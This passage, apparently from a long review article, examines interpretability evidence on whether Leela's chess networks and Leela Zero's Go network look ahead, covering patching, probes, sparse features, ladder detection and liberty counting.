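To test this, they set that single weight to zero and left the rest of the network alone. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5. That is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network has for each position. Setting the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 to zero together did much less damage. This is a good control because deleting thousands of weights should cause more general disruption than deleting one.

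The 10% figure also means that the fall was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles. L12H12 is therefore either one route among several or the main route in only some positions. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry information back.

Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiments using T82's estimate of its winning chances, measured as the value head's log odds of a win. L12H12 mattered about as much as before, although another head, L14H3, also became very important. p.b. found that Leela's value head often misses the win in composed problems, but in the filtered Lichess puzzles, at least, it does depend on the square where the 3rd move lands.

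### Heads that follow the movement of pieces

Following a line of moves means working out both where a piece will go and what it will do there. Sacrificing a knight to get a rook to h4 makes sense only because the rook gives checkmate from there.

T82 has many heads whose attention follows the movement of a particular piece. In a "knight head", each square takes information mainly from the squares a knight's move away, whether or not a knight is on any of them. By inspecting attention patterns in random positions, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They left out kings, because few of the puzzles begin with a king move, and pawns, because different heads seem to handle pawn moves and pawn captures. There are at most a handful of queen heads, and Jenner and colleagues suspect that the network combines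 rook and bishop heads for queens.

Heads like these could compute what a rook on h4 would attack while the rook is still on d4. To test whether the network uses them for this, Jenner and colleagues blocked the flow of information out of the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes the 3rd move. For a rook move from d4 to h4, they set to zero every weight in the 29 rook heads through which information flows from h4 to another square, except the one weight per head that leads back to d4. They kept that weight so that the network could still represent the rook's move and would lose only information about its consequences.

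They ran this test on puzzles with more than three plies. The knight puzzle ends with the 3rd move, so it illustrates the method but would not have been part of this test. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the network's top move fell by at least 1.5.

This intervention is far larger than deleting one weight in L12H12. For rooks, it removes about 1,800 weights, so the controls are important. Blocking information from the same square in the heads for other piece types had little effect, and so did blocking a random square. The damage therefore depended on both the square and the type of head.

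The experiment still can't separate the effect of information about the future piece from the effect of other information about that square. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that piece movement heads probably have many simpler functions as well. For example, if the 3rd move is a rook capturing an enemy rook, blocking the rook heads on that square may also remove information about what the enemy rook currently attacks. That would harm even a network that never looked ahead.

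### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

Patching shows that the 3rd move's target square matters, but not what the network stores there. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict the 3rd move from T82's activations.

They modelled the probe on L12H12. An attention head decides how much one square should take from another by comparing the vectors on the two squares, and in L12H12 this comparison often picks out the 3rd move's target square. The probe makes the same kind of comparison with weights of its own. Write $\mathbf{h}_y$ for the vector on square $y$ after some layer, $t_1$ for the target square of the first move and $t_3$ for that of the 3rd. The probe's prediction is

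$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V \mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices that each reduce a vector of 768 numbers to 32. The probe reduces the vector on the first move's target square with $V$, reduces the vector on every square with $U$, and multiplies each pair of results together to give each square a score. The softmax function turns the 64 scores into probabilities. If h4 scored 5 and every other square scored 0, for example, h4 would get a probability of 70%. (The term $c$ is a learned bias. If it is one number shared by all squares, it has no effect on the probabilities.)

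A second probe of the same form then predicts the 3rd move's source square from its target square. It receives the true target square during training, but the first probe's prediction during testing. In the knight puzzle, the first probe should predict h4 and the second d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained in the same way on a copy of T82 with random parameters reached only 15%. Their paper describes the 92% sometimes as accuracy on the whole move and sometimes as accuracy on its target square, so whole-move accuracy could be a little lower.

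The result seems reproducible. Sandmann and colleagues applied the same selection rules, which left 23,601 solved puzzles, and got 90% from the probe. They also ran all three kinds of test on puzzles that T82 gets wrong and got similar results.

The comparison with a random network rules out the possibility that the probe computes the move by itself from the layout of the pieces, but it doesn't show that the trained network follows lines of play. Nobody knows how well a probe would do on a network that encoded which squares each piece attacks and where the enemy king is weak, without following any line. It might do much better than 15%. Little Demon 2 would have been a useful extra control, because it has learned some chess but can't find the moves in these puzzles.

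Jenner told Filan that the probe on its own would be "very suggestive" but hard to interpret, and that the interventions are stronger evidence because they are causal. However, it takes some interpretation to see that the interventions concern look-ahead at all.

An experiment that combined the two would change only the encoded move. If someone could make the activations represent a different third move, and the network then switched to a first move that prepared it, this would be much stronger evidence. Jenner said in the same interview that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often hurts the network's play, but that other disturbances to them hurt it about as much. The team had no results in which adding a direction from the probe made the network choose a specific different move.

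### Sacrifices and the remaining puzzles

In 83% of the filtered puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% before filtering. In most of these puzzles the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the knight puzzle. Sacrifices are presumably especially hard for Little Demon 2, so the filter keeps a larger share of them.

Jenner and colleagues reported results separately for puzzles where the first two target squares coincide and puzzles where they differ. The effects are generally much stronger where the squares coincide, but the results for patching, the piece movement heads and the probe are qualitatively the same in both groups. The exception is L12H12. When the squares differ, deleting the weight that links the third move to the first does less damage than deleting the head's other 4,095 weights, and L12H12 matters less overall. Jenner and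 colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function in these positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz divided the puzzles more finely and measured the effect of patching each head in puzzles with three plies.

| Where the three moves land | Example | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| First two on one square, 3rd elsewhere | Sacrifice, capture, then a blow on another square | L12H12, with an average fall of 0.73 |
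| All three on one square | Sacrifice, capture, recapture | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| First elsewhere, last two on one square | The player captures the piece that has just moved | None strongly |
| Three different squares | No two moves share a target | None strongly |

The finding about the route through L12H12 therefore concerns sacrifices, which the filter made much more common than they are in the Lichess database. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference between sacrifices and other tactics. Sacrifices may require more look-ahead, or the components they found may be specialised for sacrifices. If the second is right, other tactics may use routes that nobody has found yet, and the network may have learned something specific to sacrifices rather than a general way of following moves.

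### The missing second move

The target square of the second move, Black's reply, showed no effect like that of the third move's target square. A player calculating the knight sacrifice does have to consider that reply, because the rook can give mate only after the h-pawn has captured.

In 83% of the puzzles, the second move's effect can't be tested separately because the move lands on the same square as the first. Jenner and colleagues found no sign of an effect in the other 17%. In those puzzles, blocking the flow of information in L12H12 from the third move's target square to the second's did even less than blocking the flow to the first's. Cruz confirmed the result across many groups of puzzles. Second and fourth moves with their own target squares had no significant direct effect in any group, although probes could read something about these moves from the activations.

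Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest two possible reasons. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, which is plausible because they kept only puzzles where even the small network gives it a high probability. Or removing information about the reply may not lower the first move's probability, because that move looks no worse when the opponent's best defence is left out.

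Another possible reason is that patching can only detect information that differs between the two boards. A pawn on h6 ruins the rook's mate but doesn't stop Black from capturing on g6, so the network's representation of that capture may be much the same in both runs. Replacing it would then change little, even if the network relied on it heavily. Testing this would require altered boards that change the opponent's reply without changing the player's own moves.

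So far, the causal evidence covers only the player's own moves. It is consistent with a network that works through the line in order, but also with one that links the first and third moves directly, as a stored multi-move pattern would, without working out the move between them.

Jenner and colleagues also can't explain why target squares matter so much more than source squares. The rook's starting square is as much a part of its move as its target square, h4, and the policy head reads both.

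### Ordinary positions

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that T82 looks ahead in every position. They point out that even people judge many positions without calculating. In a comment on the post, Jenner gave an informal impression that the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Jenner also noted that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. The puzzle results therefore do not measure how much of that strength depends on look-ahead.

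When Filan asked about positions where the tests find nothing, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead probably always happens, because it would be hard for a network to switch off a circuit completely. In many positions, simpler rules would already give the right move, so removing the look-ahead would not change the output. Jenner may be right, but his guess would be hard to test with these methods because they detect look-ahead only through its effect on the output.

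### Which algorithm, and how many lines

In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead". In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, they called them "clear evidence" instead. They state in both versions that the experiments follow a single line of play, and don't test whether T82 compares several lines or reveal how the look-ahead works.

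Jenner described two possible algorithms to Filan. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the mate on h4, and look for a first move that prepares it. Or it might consider several first moves, find a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to evaluate them. Either algorithm would store information about the rook's move at the h4 square and carry it to the g6 square, so the experiments can't distinguish them.

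*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines this path in more detail in BT4, a stronger Leela network. The method approximates each layer with a large set of features, only 30 of which are active on a square at once, and removes features one at a time to see how the move probabilities and later features change. In one example, a mate in two also begins with a knight sacrifice on g6 and ends with a rook on h4. While BT4 chooses the knight move, features on g6 encode that the pawn on h7 covers that square, and a group of features for rook attacks is active on h4. Features in layer 14 then carry information from h4 to g6.

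In another example, BT4 defends against a threatened mate on h7 by moving a knight. A layer 13 feature on h7 marks that the knight can defend that square, and a layer 14 feature carries this information to the knight's destination square. Both cases resemble what Jenner and colleagues found in T82, including the flow of information from a later event to the current move. But they are individual cases, and the features only approximate the layers they replace. Some features may also describe the current board rather than a future one. For example, the pawn on h7 already covers g6, so the feature in the earlier example needn't represent Black's capture there.

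The team tested whether T82 compares lines only in an informal trial, which Jenner described to Filan. It set up a few puzzles by hand in which two different first moves led to much the same checkmate. The network's evaluation stayed high when the team intervened on either move alone, but intervening on both lowered it by more than the sum of the two separate effects, as expected if the network needs only one of the two routes to work. The team couldn't easily find many such puzzles automatically, so it never turned the trial into a full experiment.

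## Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play as far as the player's second turn. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz applied their methods to the same network, T82. Some experiments follow a line to its 5th and 7th moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Others use positions where T82 splits its probability between two first moves, to see whether it represents what comes after each.

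### Labels for target squares

Patching results depend heavily on which moves in a line share a target square, so Cruz labels each puzzle by this pattern. The first move's target square is number 1. If a later move lands on a square that an earlier move landed on, it gets that square's number. Otherwise it gets the next unused number. In the knight puzzle, the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4, so the label is 112. Three moves to three different squares give 123. If the third move captures the piece that has just moved, the label is 122.

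In an 11223 puzzle, the player gives up a piece on one square and another on a second square, then plays the 5th move to a third. An M before the label means the line ends in checkmate, and an N means it doesn't. The labels ignore source squares because splitting the 112 puzzles by source square made no significant difference to the patching results.

For five-ply lines, Cruz reused Jenner and colleagues' set of about 22,500 filtered puzzles. Seven-ply puzzles are rarer, so Cruz collected 2,200 with looser filters. The small comparison network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be predictable. T82 still had to give each of the first three moves a probability of at least 50%, but it did not have to find the fifth or seventh.

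### The 5th and 7th moves

In most groups of five-ply puzzles, patching the fifth move's target square noticeably changes the log odds of the correct first move. The size of the change depends on where the last three moves land.

| Five-ply group | The 3rd, 4th and 5th moves | Effect of patching the 5th move's target square | Three-ply equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player strikes elsewhere | Strong | 112 |
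| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate | 123 |
| 11233 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that has just moved | Barely any | 122 |

The three-ply equivalents come in the same order when Cruz patches the 3rd move's target square. For the 7th move, the weakest arrangement is still the weakest, but the other two are about equal, and this pattern holds only for groups whose lines begin the same way.

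Cruz takes the repeated order as a sign that T82 uses similar mechanisms for the 3rd, 5th and 7th moves. This is reasonable, since a network that stored three-ply and five-ply tactics as unrelated patterns would have no obvious reason to treat them alike. But the order might also come from chess itself. A move that follows a sacrifice usually has to justify the lost material, or the whole line fails, whereas capturing a piece that has just moved may only add to an existing advantage. Any network that is good at tactics might therefore show the same order, however it finds the moves.

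The attention heads give more direct evidence of reuse. L12H12, the head that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the first's, also carries it from the 5th move's target square. In 11223 puzzles, it sends this information to the target squares of both the first and 3rd moves. L13H3, one layer later, carries information from the 3rd move's square to the first's in some of the same puzzles. T82 could therefore in principle pass information back in two steps, from the 5th move to the 3rd and then to the first. Nobody has tested whether it does, and the direct route from the 5th move to the first bypasses the 3rd.

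In 12334 puzzles, L12H12 mostly connects the 3rd move to the first, although Cruz expected it to start from the 5th. In 12344 puzzles, it seems to do something else entirely. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in mate. In other lines, a third head, L12H17, performs part of its function, although patching L12H17 has no significant effect in three-ply puzzles. If T82 has a general mechanism for following moves, the parts found so far are fairly specialised.

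Cruz also trained probes to predict the target square of each move in the line. In 12345 puzzles, where no two moves share a target square, the probes predict both players' moves with high accuracy. Accuracy generally peaks at layer 13 and falls for moves further ahead, except that the 4th move (the opponent's) is harder to predict than the 5th (the player's).

This is odd if the network works through the line in order, because the 5th move answers the 4th. The opponent may often have several replies here, with the player having the same strong move against all of them. Jenner and colleagues' filter allows this because it requires only the opponent's *first* reply to be predictable. Alternatively, T82 may link the player's moves to each other without working out the opponent's replies. The patching results fit the second explanation slightly better, since the opponent's moves have no significant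 direct effect in any group.

Seven plies seem to be near the limit. In 1123456 puzzles, the probe for the 7th move does only slightly better on T82 than on a network with random parameters, and Cruz describes the patching effects in the seven-ply groups as "small but not negligible". An effect this small is hard to interpret. The 7th move's target square often matters for other reasons, such as an undefended piece already standing there. The looser filters could also reduce the effect, because T82 may not have found the 7th move in some of these puzzles. The evidence for look-ahead is reasonably good at five plies for certain kinds of tactic, but weak at seven.

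### Puzzles with two candidate lines

To study alternatives, Cruz needed positions where T82 seriously considers two first moves and has a clear continuation for each. Call the network's more likely line A and the other line B. The conditions were:

- T82 gives each of the two first moves at least 30%.
- After either first move, it gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one 3rd move at least 70%.
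- One of the lines is the puzzle's solution, which has exactly three plies and doesn't end in mate.
- The two first moves and the two 3rd moves land on four different squares.
- The small network finds the puzzle hard but the opponent's reply predictable.

Of the 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database, 609 passed, or about one in 6,700. Cruz excluded mates because T82 seems to handle them differently.

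Cruz next altered each board so that both first moves remained legal but T82 rated both much lower. The same altered board served both lines, to avoid treating them differently by accident. To single out one line, Cruz ran T82 on the original puzzle and replaced the activations on a square belonging to A or B with those from the altered board, then measured the log odds of both first moves.

Patching the target square of B's first move consistently made A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the target square of B's third move often made A's first move more likely too. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and they varied between the four groups in the detailed results (36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles).

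According to Cruz, patching squares from one line "often" leads T82 to pick the other, but the paper gives no percentage. A switch doesn't require a large effect in these puzzles. Each first move starts with at least 30% probability, so the favourite has at most 70%. A fall of 0.85 in the favourite's logit is therefore always enough to put the other move ahead, and any fall is enough if the two start level.

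Also, only one of the two lines can be correct, because a Lichess puzzle has only one winning move. T82 therefore splits its probability between the solution and a mistake. If it followed both lines to the end and compared the results reliably, it should have settled on the solution. The selected positions are the ones where it didn't, so they may be poor places to look for successful comparison.

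### What a rise in the other move's probability shows

Cruz's results meet both conditions in the working definition of search, because T82 represents two rival lines at once, and making one line worse raises the probability of the other's first move. But the second condition is much easier to meet than it looks, because a network's move probabilities must add up to 1.

Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the logits of the two first moves. If these moves share nearly all the probability, then

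$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \approx x_A - x_B$$

Suppose both moves start at 50%, and patching B's 3rd move lowers $x_B$ by 0.5 without affecting $x_A$. The probability of A's first move rises to 62%, although nothing about line A has changed inside the network. The final conversion of logits into probabilities produces the whole effect.

A third legal move, C, would help distinguish the cases. If patching line B changes only B's logit, the ratio $p_A/p_C$ stays the same. If T82 had been lowering A's logit because it evaluated B as better, the ratio should rise. Cruz measured log odds, which can't distinguish these cases.

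Even so, T82 appears to use information about the 3rd move of *each* line when it scores that line's first move, which is more than Jenner and colleagues showed. A simple chess program could search by scoring each first move based on its best continuation and then playing the highest-scoring move. Such a program would compare its lines only at the end, as T82 may do. Cruz's experiment leaves open whether T82's scores reflect how well each line turns out, or only whether the squares involved fit a familiar tactic. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

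Deleting single attention weights in L12H12 also suggests that the lines stay separate. The head carries information from line A's third move to its first and from line B's third move to its first, but little between the two lines.

Some crossing between lines appears in puzzles that Cruz made by hand, where two different first moves each lead to mate in two. (No suitable puzzle turned up in the Lichess database.) In these puzzles, L12H12 also links the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. Because the positions are so unusual, it could equally be a less precise version of the head's usual behaviour. T82 sometimes chooses neither mate, even when the puzzle looks simple.

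### Sparse features in BT4

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Rui Lin and colleagues (2026), studies the same question without choosing squares in advance. It tries to break the whole computation of BT4, the stronger Leela network, into parts that people can interpret.

Each of BT4's 15 layers has an attention module and a feed-forward module (or MLP), which processes each square separately. For each MLP, Lin and colleagues trained a "transcoder", a substitute that maps the same input $\mathbf{x}$ to nearly the same output:

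$$\mathbf{z} = \operatorname{TopK}(W_E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_E), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_D$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has 16,384 entries, called features. TopK keeps the 30 largest on each square and sets the rest to zero. Because so few are active at once, each is more likely to represent one recognisable thing.

Attention modules get a similar substitute, called Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. It replaces BT4's 32 heads per layer with 16,384 very simple ones, again with 30 active on each square. Each simple head carries a single number from square to square. Its activation on square $i$ is

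$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{w}_V \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention that square $i$ pays to square $j$. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed, so a researcher can trace a feature on h7 back to a bishop on d3.

Lin and colleagues checked some of the features against rules. One that marks enemy knights has perfect precision and recall. Another, in the last layer, marks the target square of BT4's preferred move and is correct on 99.2% of the squares where it is active. More complicated tactical features fit their descriptions less well. One for squares where the player's queen or rook can give mate has a precision of 64.5%. The substitutes also lose some information, though they explain more than 60% of the variance in each module's output.

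To find out what supports a particular move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature's contribution from BT4's activations and let the rest of the network run as usual. They keep the features that most affect the move's probability (200 in the case studies). They then remove each of these in turn and measure how much the later ones change. If the change exceeds 10% of the later feature's activation, they link the two. The linked features form the move's "reasoning pathway".

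### A checkmate that BT4 underrates

The main case study is the position mentioned earlier in which BT4 misses a mate in one. White's queen on h3 can capture the h7 pawn with checkmate because a bishop on d3 protects the queen there. BT4 gives this move 28.8%, behind a pawn capture on g7 (35.8%) and just ahead of a queen capture on d7 (26.1%).

The pathway for the mate takes into account whether h7 is attacked and defended. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowers the mate's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%, and a stronger intervention on the same features lowers it to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that the black rook on f7 defends along its row. It is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, and inactive on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to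 h7, as though the rook defended the pawn there, the mate's probability fell to 9.32%.

Their explanation of the mistake is less convincing. Removing White's pawn on g2 raises the mate's probability to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects the pawn raises it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the queen on h3 look safely protected, so BT4 has less reason to move it and favors a cautious continuation. But when they weakened the feature for queen exchanges, which is supposed to carry this effect, the mate gained only 3.62 percentage points and the other queen move 2.03. Removing the pawn feature had added about 62 points to the mate and almost eliminated the other queen move, so most of the pawn's influence must reach the decision by some other route.

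The mate in one is also limited as evidence of look-ahead because it needs only one ply, and the features in its pathway mostly describe what the pieces attack and defend on the current board. In a harder example from the same paper, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that preserves White's advantage. Lin and colleagues interpret the pathway for this move as including a later queen check on f7 and a plausible reply, Black's queen to e7. This is only one position, though, and their interpretation depends on how they labeled the features.

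### Overlap, cohesion and coupling

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of BT4's two most likely moves across many positions. They used three measures.

Path overlap is calculated from the 100 most influential features for each move. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets with 13 features in common have an overlap of 13/187, or about 7%.

| Positions | Mean path overlap |
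|---|---|
| All | 7.05% |
| Confident (top two moves at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% |
| Confused (top two moves at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

Path cohesion measures how strongly features within one pathway affect each other, as the average relative change in a later feature when an earlier one is removed. Path coupling is the same average for pairs with one feature from each pathway. In confident positions, cohesion is 67.1% and coupling is 1.8%. Cohesion is also higher than coupling in the other groups.

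Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel. In their measurements, BT4 does mostly use different features to support different moves, but the policy head's design would encourage this even without look-ahead. The head scores a move from the vectors on its source and target squares, and in the later layers the influential features are concentrated on those squares. Moves with different squares therefore tend to have different features, which is also why the overlap is highest when moves share a source square.

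The figures for confident positions need particular caution. When the top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart, the second has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues concentrate on moves above 25% in their case studies because the pathways of less likely moves are noisier. The clearest separation therefore comes from positions where BT4 gives one of the moves very little probability. The confused positions are better for studying a choice, but they have about five times as much overlap.

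### Parallel lines without a shown comparison

Cruz gives evidence that T82 uses the third move from each of two lines, but examines only a few squares. Lin and colleagues trace influence through all of BT4, but their three measures don't separate features about future moves from features about the current board. Both find that their network processes candidate moves largely independently of one another.

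Neither shows BT4 comparing one line's value with another's before the output. If BT4 made this comparison, removing features that support one move should change features that support the other. The low coupling suggests that such effects are weak on average, but they could still exist. Two sets of 100 features give up to 10,000 pairs, so a comparison that used only a few dozen of them would barely affect the average.

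For a set of puzzles where T82 chooses the wrong move, Sandmann and colleagues used its value head to evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the chosen one. The position after the correct move scored higher 97.0% of the time, so T82's policy evidently doesn't choose moves by evaluating where each one leads and taking the best. The closest thing to a comparison of lines is still the informal trial with two mating lines that Jenner described to Filan, but that trial tested the value head and covered only a few puzzles.

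*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, shows what stronger evidence could look like. It describes a winner-takes-all mechanism in which the network's representation of one possible path suppresses its representation of another. When the researchers disabled the connections responsible, both stayed active. The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it can run the same layers repeatedly while the paths compete, whereas T82 and BT4 have to finish any such competition within 15 layers.

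## How Leela Zero's network judges a ladder

The chess experiments followed lines of three to seven plies, but ladders can show how a network handles a much longer forced sequence. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) looked for the parts of Leela Zero's network that detect a ladder breaker. Du, then an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to know whether a network trained to match a search had learned to search internally.

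Du used Leela Zero's strongest network, which has 40 residual blocks and 47 million parameters. Each block outputs 256 channels, and each channel is a 19×19 grid with one number per board point. Because the blocks are residual, a channel tends to keep its meaning from one block to the next. KataGo was less suitable because its network receives information about ladders as input.

### Fifty pairs of boards

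Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of the same ladder with the attacker to move, but one also has a breaker, a single defender's stone on the ladder's path. Any difference in the network's output between the two boards therefore comes from the breaker.

The log probability that the policy head gives to continuing the ladder averages −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The network therefore takes the breaker into account in a single forward pass.

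To find out where it does so, Du patched activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it. Write $\ell$ for the average log probability. The effect of a replacement is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}} - \ell_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 0% means that replacing the activations made no difference, and 100% means that the network treats the ladder as if the breaker were on the board.

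### One channel in the first five blocks

Du first measured how much the blocks influence the output through one another, and found that the first five or so have a very large effect and behave very differently from the rest. Replacing channel 118 in layers 0 to 4 (Du counts the first block as layer 0) closed 79.9% of the gap. Replacing the next most important channel, 244, closed 15.7%. The table converts these shares back into probabilities.

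| Activations replaced | Effect | Equivalent probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0–4 | 15.7% | 27% |
| Channel 118, layers 0–4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Channel 118 has 361 numbers in each layer, so this intervention changes 1,805 numbers, about 0.05% of the 40 blocks' output. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the effects of separate channels needn't add up to 100%, because some parts of a network can have the opposite effect, and Du found several late layers that do.

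After this bottleneck, the information spreads out. When Du patched the 256 channels one at a time, 104 had an effect below 1%. Du takes this as a sign that much of the network has nothing to do with ladders, but the other 152 channels each had an effect of 1% or more. Du decided that a full map of the route from channel 118 to the output would take too much computation and be too large to understand.

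The computation that produces channel 118 is also mostly unexplained. Du identified 154 layer-channel pairs in layers 0 to 3 that seem to contribute to it, about 15% of the pairs in those layers. Together they recover only 31.5% of the gap, roughly two-fifths of what channel 118 accounts for.

Channel 118 seems to register that a stone stands in a certain direction, but it doesn't detect whether there is a ladder for that stone to break. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder on the board, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. Other parts of the network must therefore detect the ladder.

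All these results are for ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman found that each of the other three directions has a similar early feature. A convolution doesn't rotate its weights, so the network has to learn each direction separately. A network that played out the moves would also have to do this, so finding separate features does little to show which method Leela Zero uses.

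### How fast information can travel

It matters that channel 118 is so early in the network because the two convolutions in each block carry information at most two points. A breaker $n$ points from the ladder move, measured by the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances, can't affect the activations at that move before about $n/2$ blocks.

On Du's example board, the breaker needs at least four blocks to affect the network's computation at the ladder move, which implies that it is about eight points away. Channel 118 differs drastically between the boards with and without the breaker by layer 4, the fifth block, so the network has the information almost as early as possible.

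A ladder moves one point along the diagonal every four plies, so it takes about 32 plies to cover eight points. Four blocks contain only eight convolutions. The table compares the earliest block at which a breaker could matter with the number of blocks the network would need to play out the ladder at one ply per convolution.

| Distance to the breaker | Plies until the ladder arrives | Blocks before the breaker can matter | Blocks to play out the ladder |
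|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 points | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 points | 48 | 6 | 24 |
| 16 points | 64 | 8 | 32 |

With 40 blocks, this network is deep enough to play out even a long ladder one ply at a time, but the timing makes such a simulation very unlikely. Even if the network handled four plies at once, which it could do because the shape repeats after four, a simulation that started from the chased stones would have to run out to the breaker and bring the result back. That would take about eight blocks instead of four. The information arrives too early for this round trip, but a signal that starts at the breaker and spreads back along the diagonal could arrive in time.

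Du writes that the network has judged the ladder by layer 4. This slightly overstates the result, because channel 118 hardly changes when the ladder is removed. The network has detected the breaker by layer 4, but it still has 35 blocks in which to combine this with the rest of the position. Du also replaced the channel over the whole board and in all five layers together, so the 79.9% doesn't show that the information had already reached the ladder move.

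### A shortcut that gives the right answer

Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with "simple heuristics" and does not search internally. Besides the timing, this is supported by channel 118's signal, which stays the same when the ladder is removed. If the network produced that signal by following the chase move by move, removing the ladder should change it.

The network also judges a ladder much less accurately if the ladder has already run for a while when the test begins. It does worse with very short starts too, so Du used only two starting lengths. A ladder that is further along has fewer plies left, which should make it easier for a network that calculates. Du attributes the worse results on long ladders to their rarity in the training data, since players almost never play ladders out in real games.

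Du found a few channels whose activations seemed to play out the ladder, but they had no causal role in the decision. The post mentions this briefly and gives no figures. It is still a useful warning against relying on activations alone, because a researcher who had only looked at those channels, or trained a probe on them, could easily have reported that Leela Zero simulates ladders.

Other experiments show the distance over which a shortcut can work. In 2017 and 2018, David Wu, who later created KataGo, trained small convolutional networks and described the results in *GoNN* under the name lightvector. Networks trained to identify every group that a ladder could capture needed only three or four residual blocks for ladders of up to about ten points, close to the convolutions' maximum reach. Near that limit the networks became less certain, and might give a working ladder a probability of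 70% instead of more than 95%. They were least certain about stones near the edge of the six-point-wide band that affects the ladder.

For longer ladders, Wu added a block that computes a running average along each diagonal, giving the most weight to the first stones in the way. The block does not play out any moves, but with it the network judged ladders fairly accurately even when they extended well beyond the reach of its convolutions.

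The result of an ordinary ladder depends on what the chase runs into first, so scanning the diagonal gives the same answer as reading out every move. The two methods would give different answers on harder boards, for instance where the attacker can capture the ladder breaker with a threat just as the ladder arrives. Du tested only single stones that break the ladder in the simplest way, so there is no evidence of what this network does when scanning the diagonal would give the wrong answer.

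The pairs also compare a breaker only with no extra stone, never with a stone just off the path that leaves the ladder working, so channel 118 might respond to any defending stone in roughly the right direction. Moving the stone one point at a time, as Uberdude suggested for xela's boards, would show how precise the channel is. Another 40-block Leela Zero network judged xela's boards correctly although the breaker was about six blocks away, which suggests that the first five blocks aren't always enough.

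### Counting liberties

In a comment on Du's post, Wu described a similar weakness in how Leela Zero counts liberties. Its users had collected positions in which the network fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or soon will be. Wu took this as a sign that such networks learn "a bunch of heuristics on top of heuristics" that almost always work, rather than a general and correct algorithm. The positions where these heuristics fail are too rare for training to correct them all.

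Wu also doubted that the networks count liberties literally. Strong players care more about how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, but one is an eye and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move. The capture then takes three moves. A network that learned to estimate this number would have to handle more exceptions than one that counted liberties.

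Wu had earlier explained in more detail how KataGo might count the same liberties more than once in an encircled group, comparing this to a game of telephone. A stone might receive a count of three liberties from its eastern neighbour, add one of its own, and pass four to the west. This gives the right total for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the total can keep growing.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this is essentially what happens. In test positions, breaking the ring usually removed the error, even when the group inside was still surrounded. This shows the ring matters, but Wu inferred the mechanism from the network's outputs rather than its activations. The limits of convolution can't be the whole explanation, because Tseng and colleagues' transformer made the same error.

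Wu recommended that researchers study eyes before liberties. A network that counts one eye twice around a ring should rate the group as certainly safe. A mistaken liberty count has less predictable effects, since the number of liberties a group needs depends on its neighbours.

### Later work on Go networks

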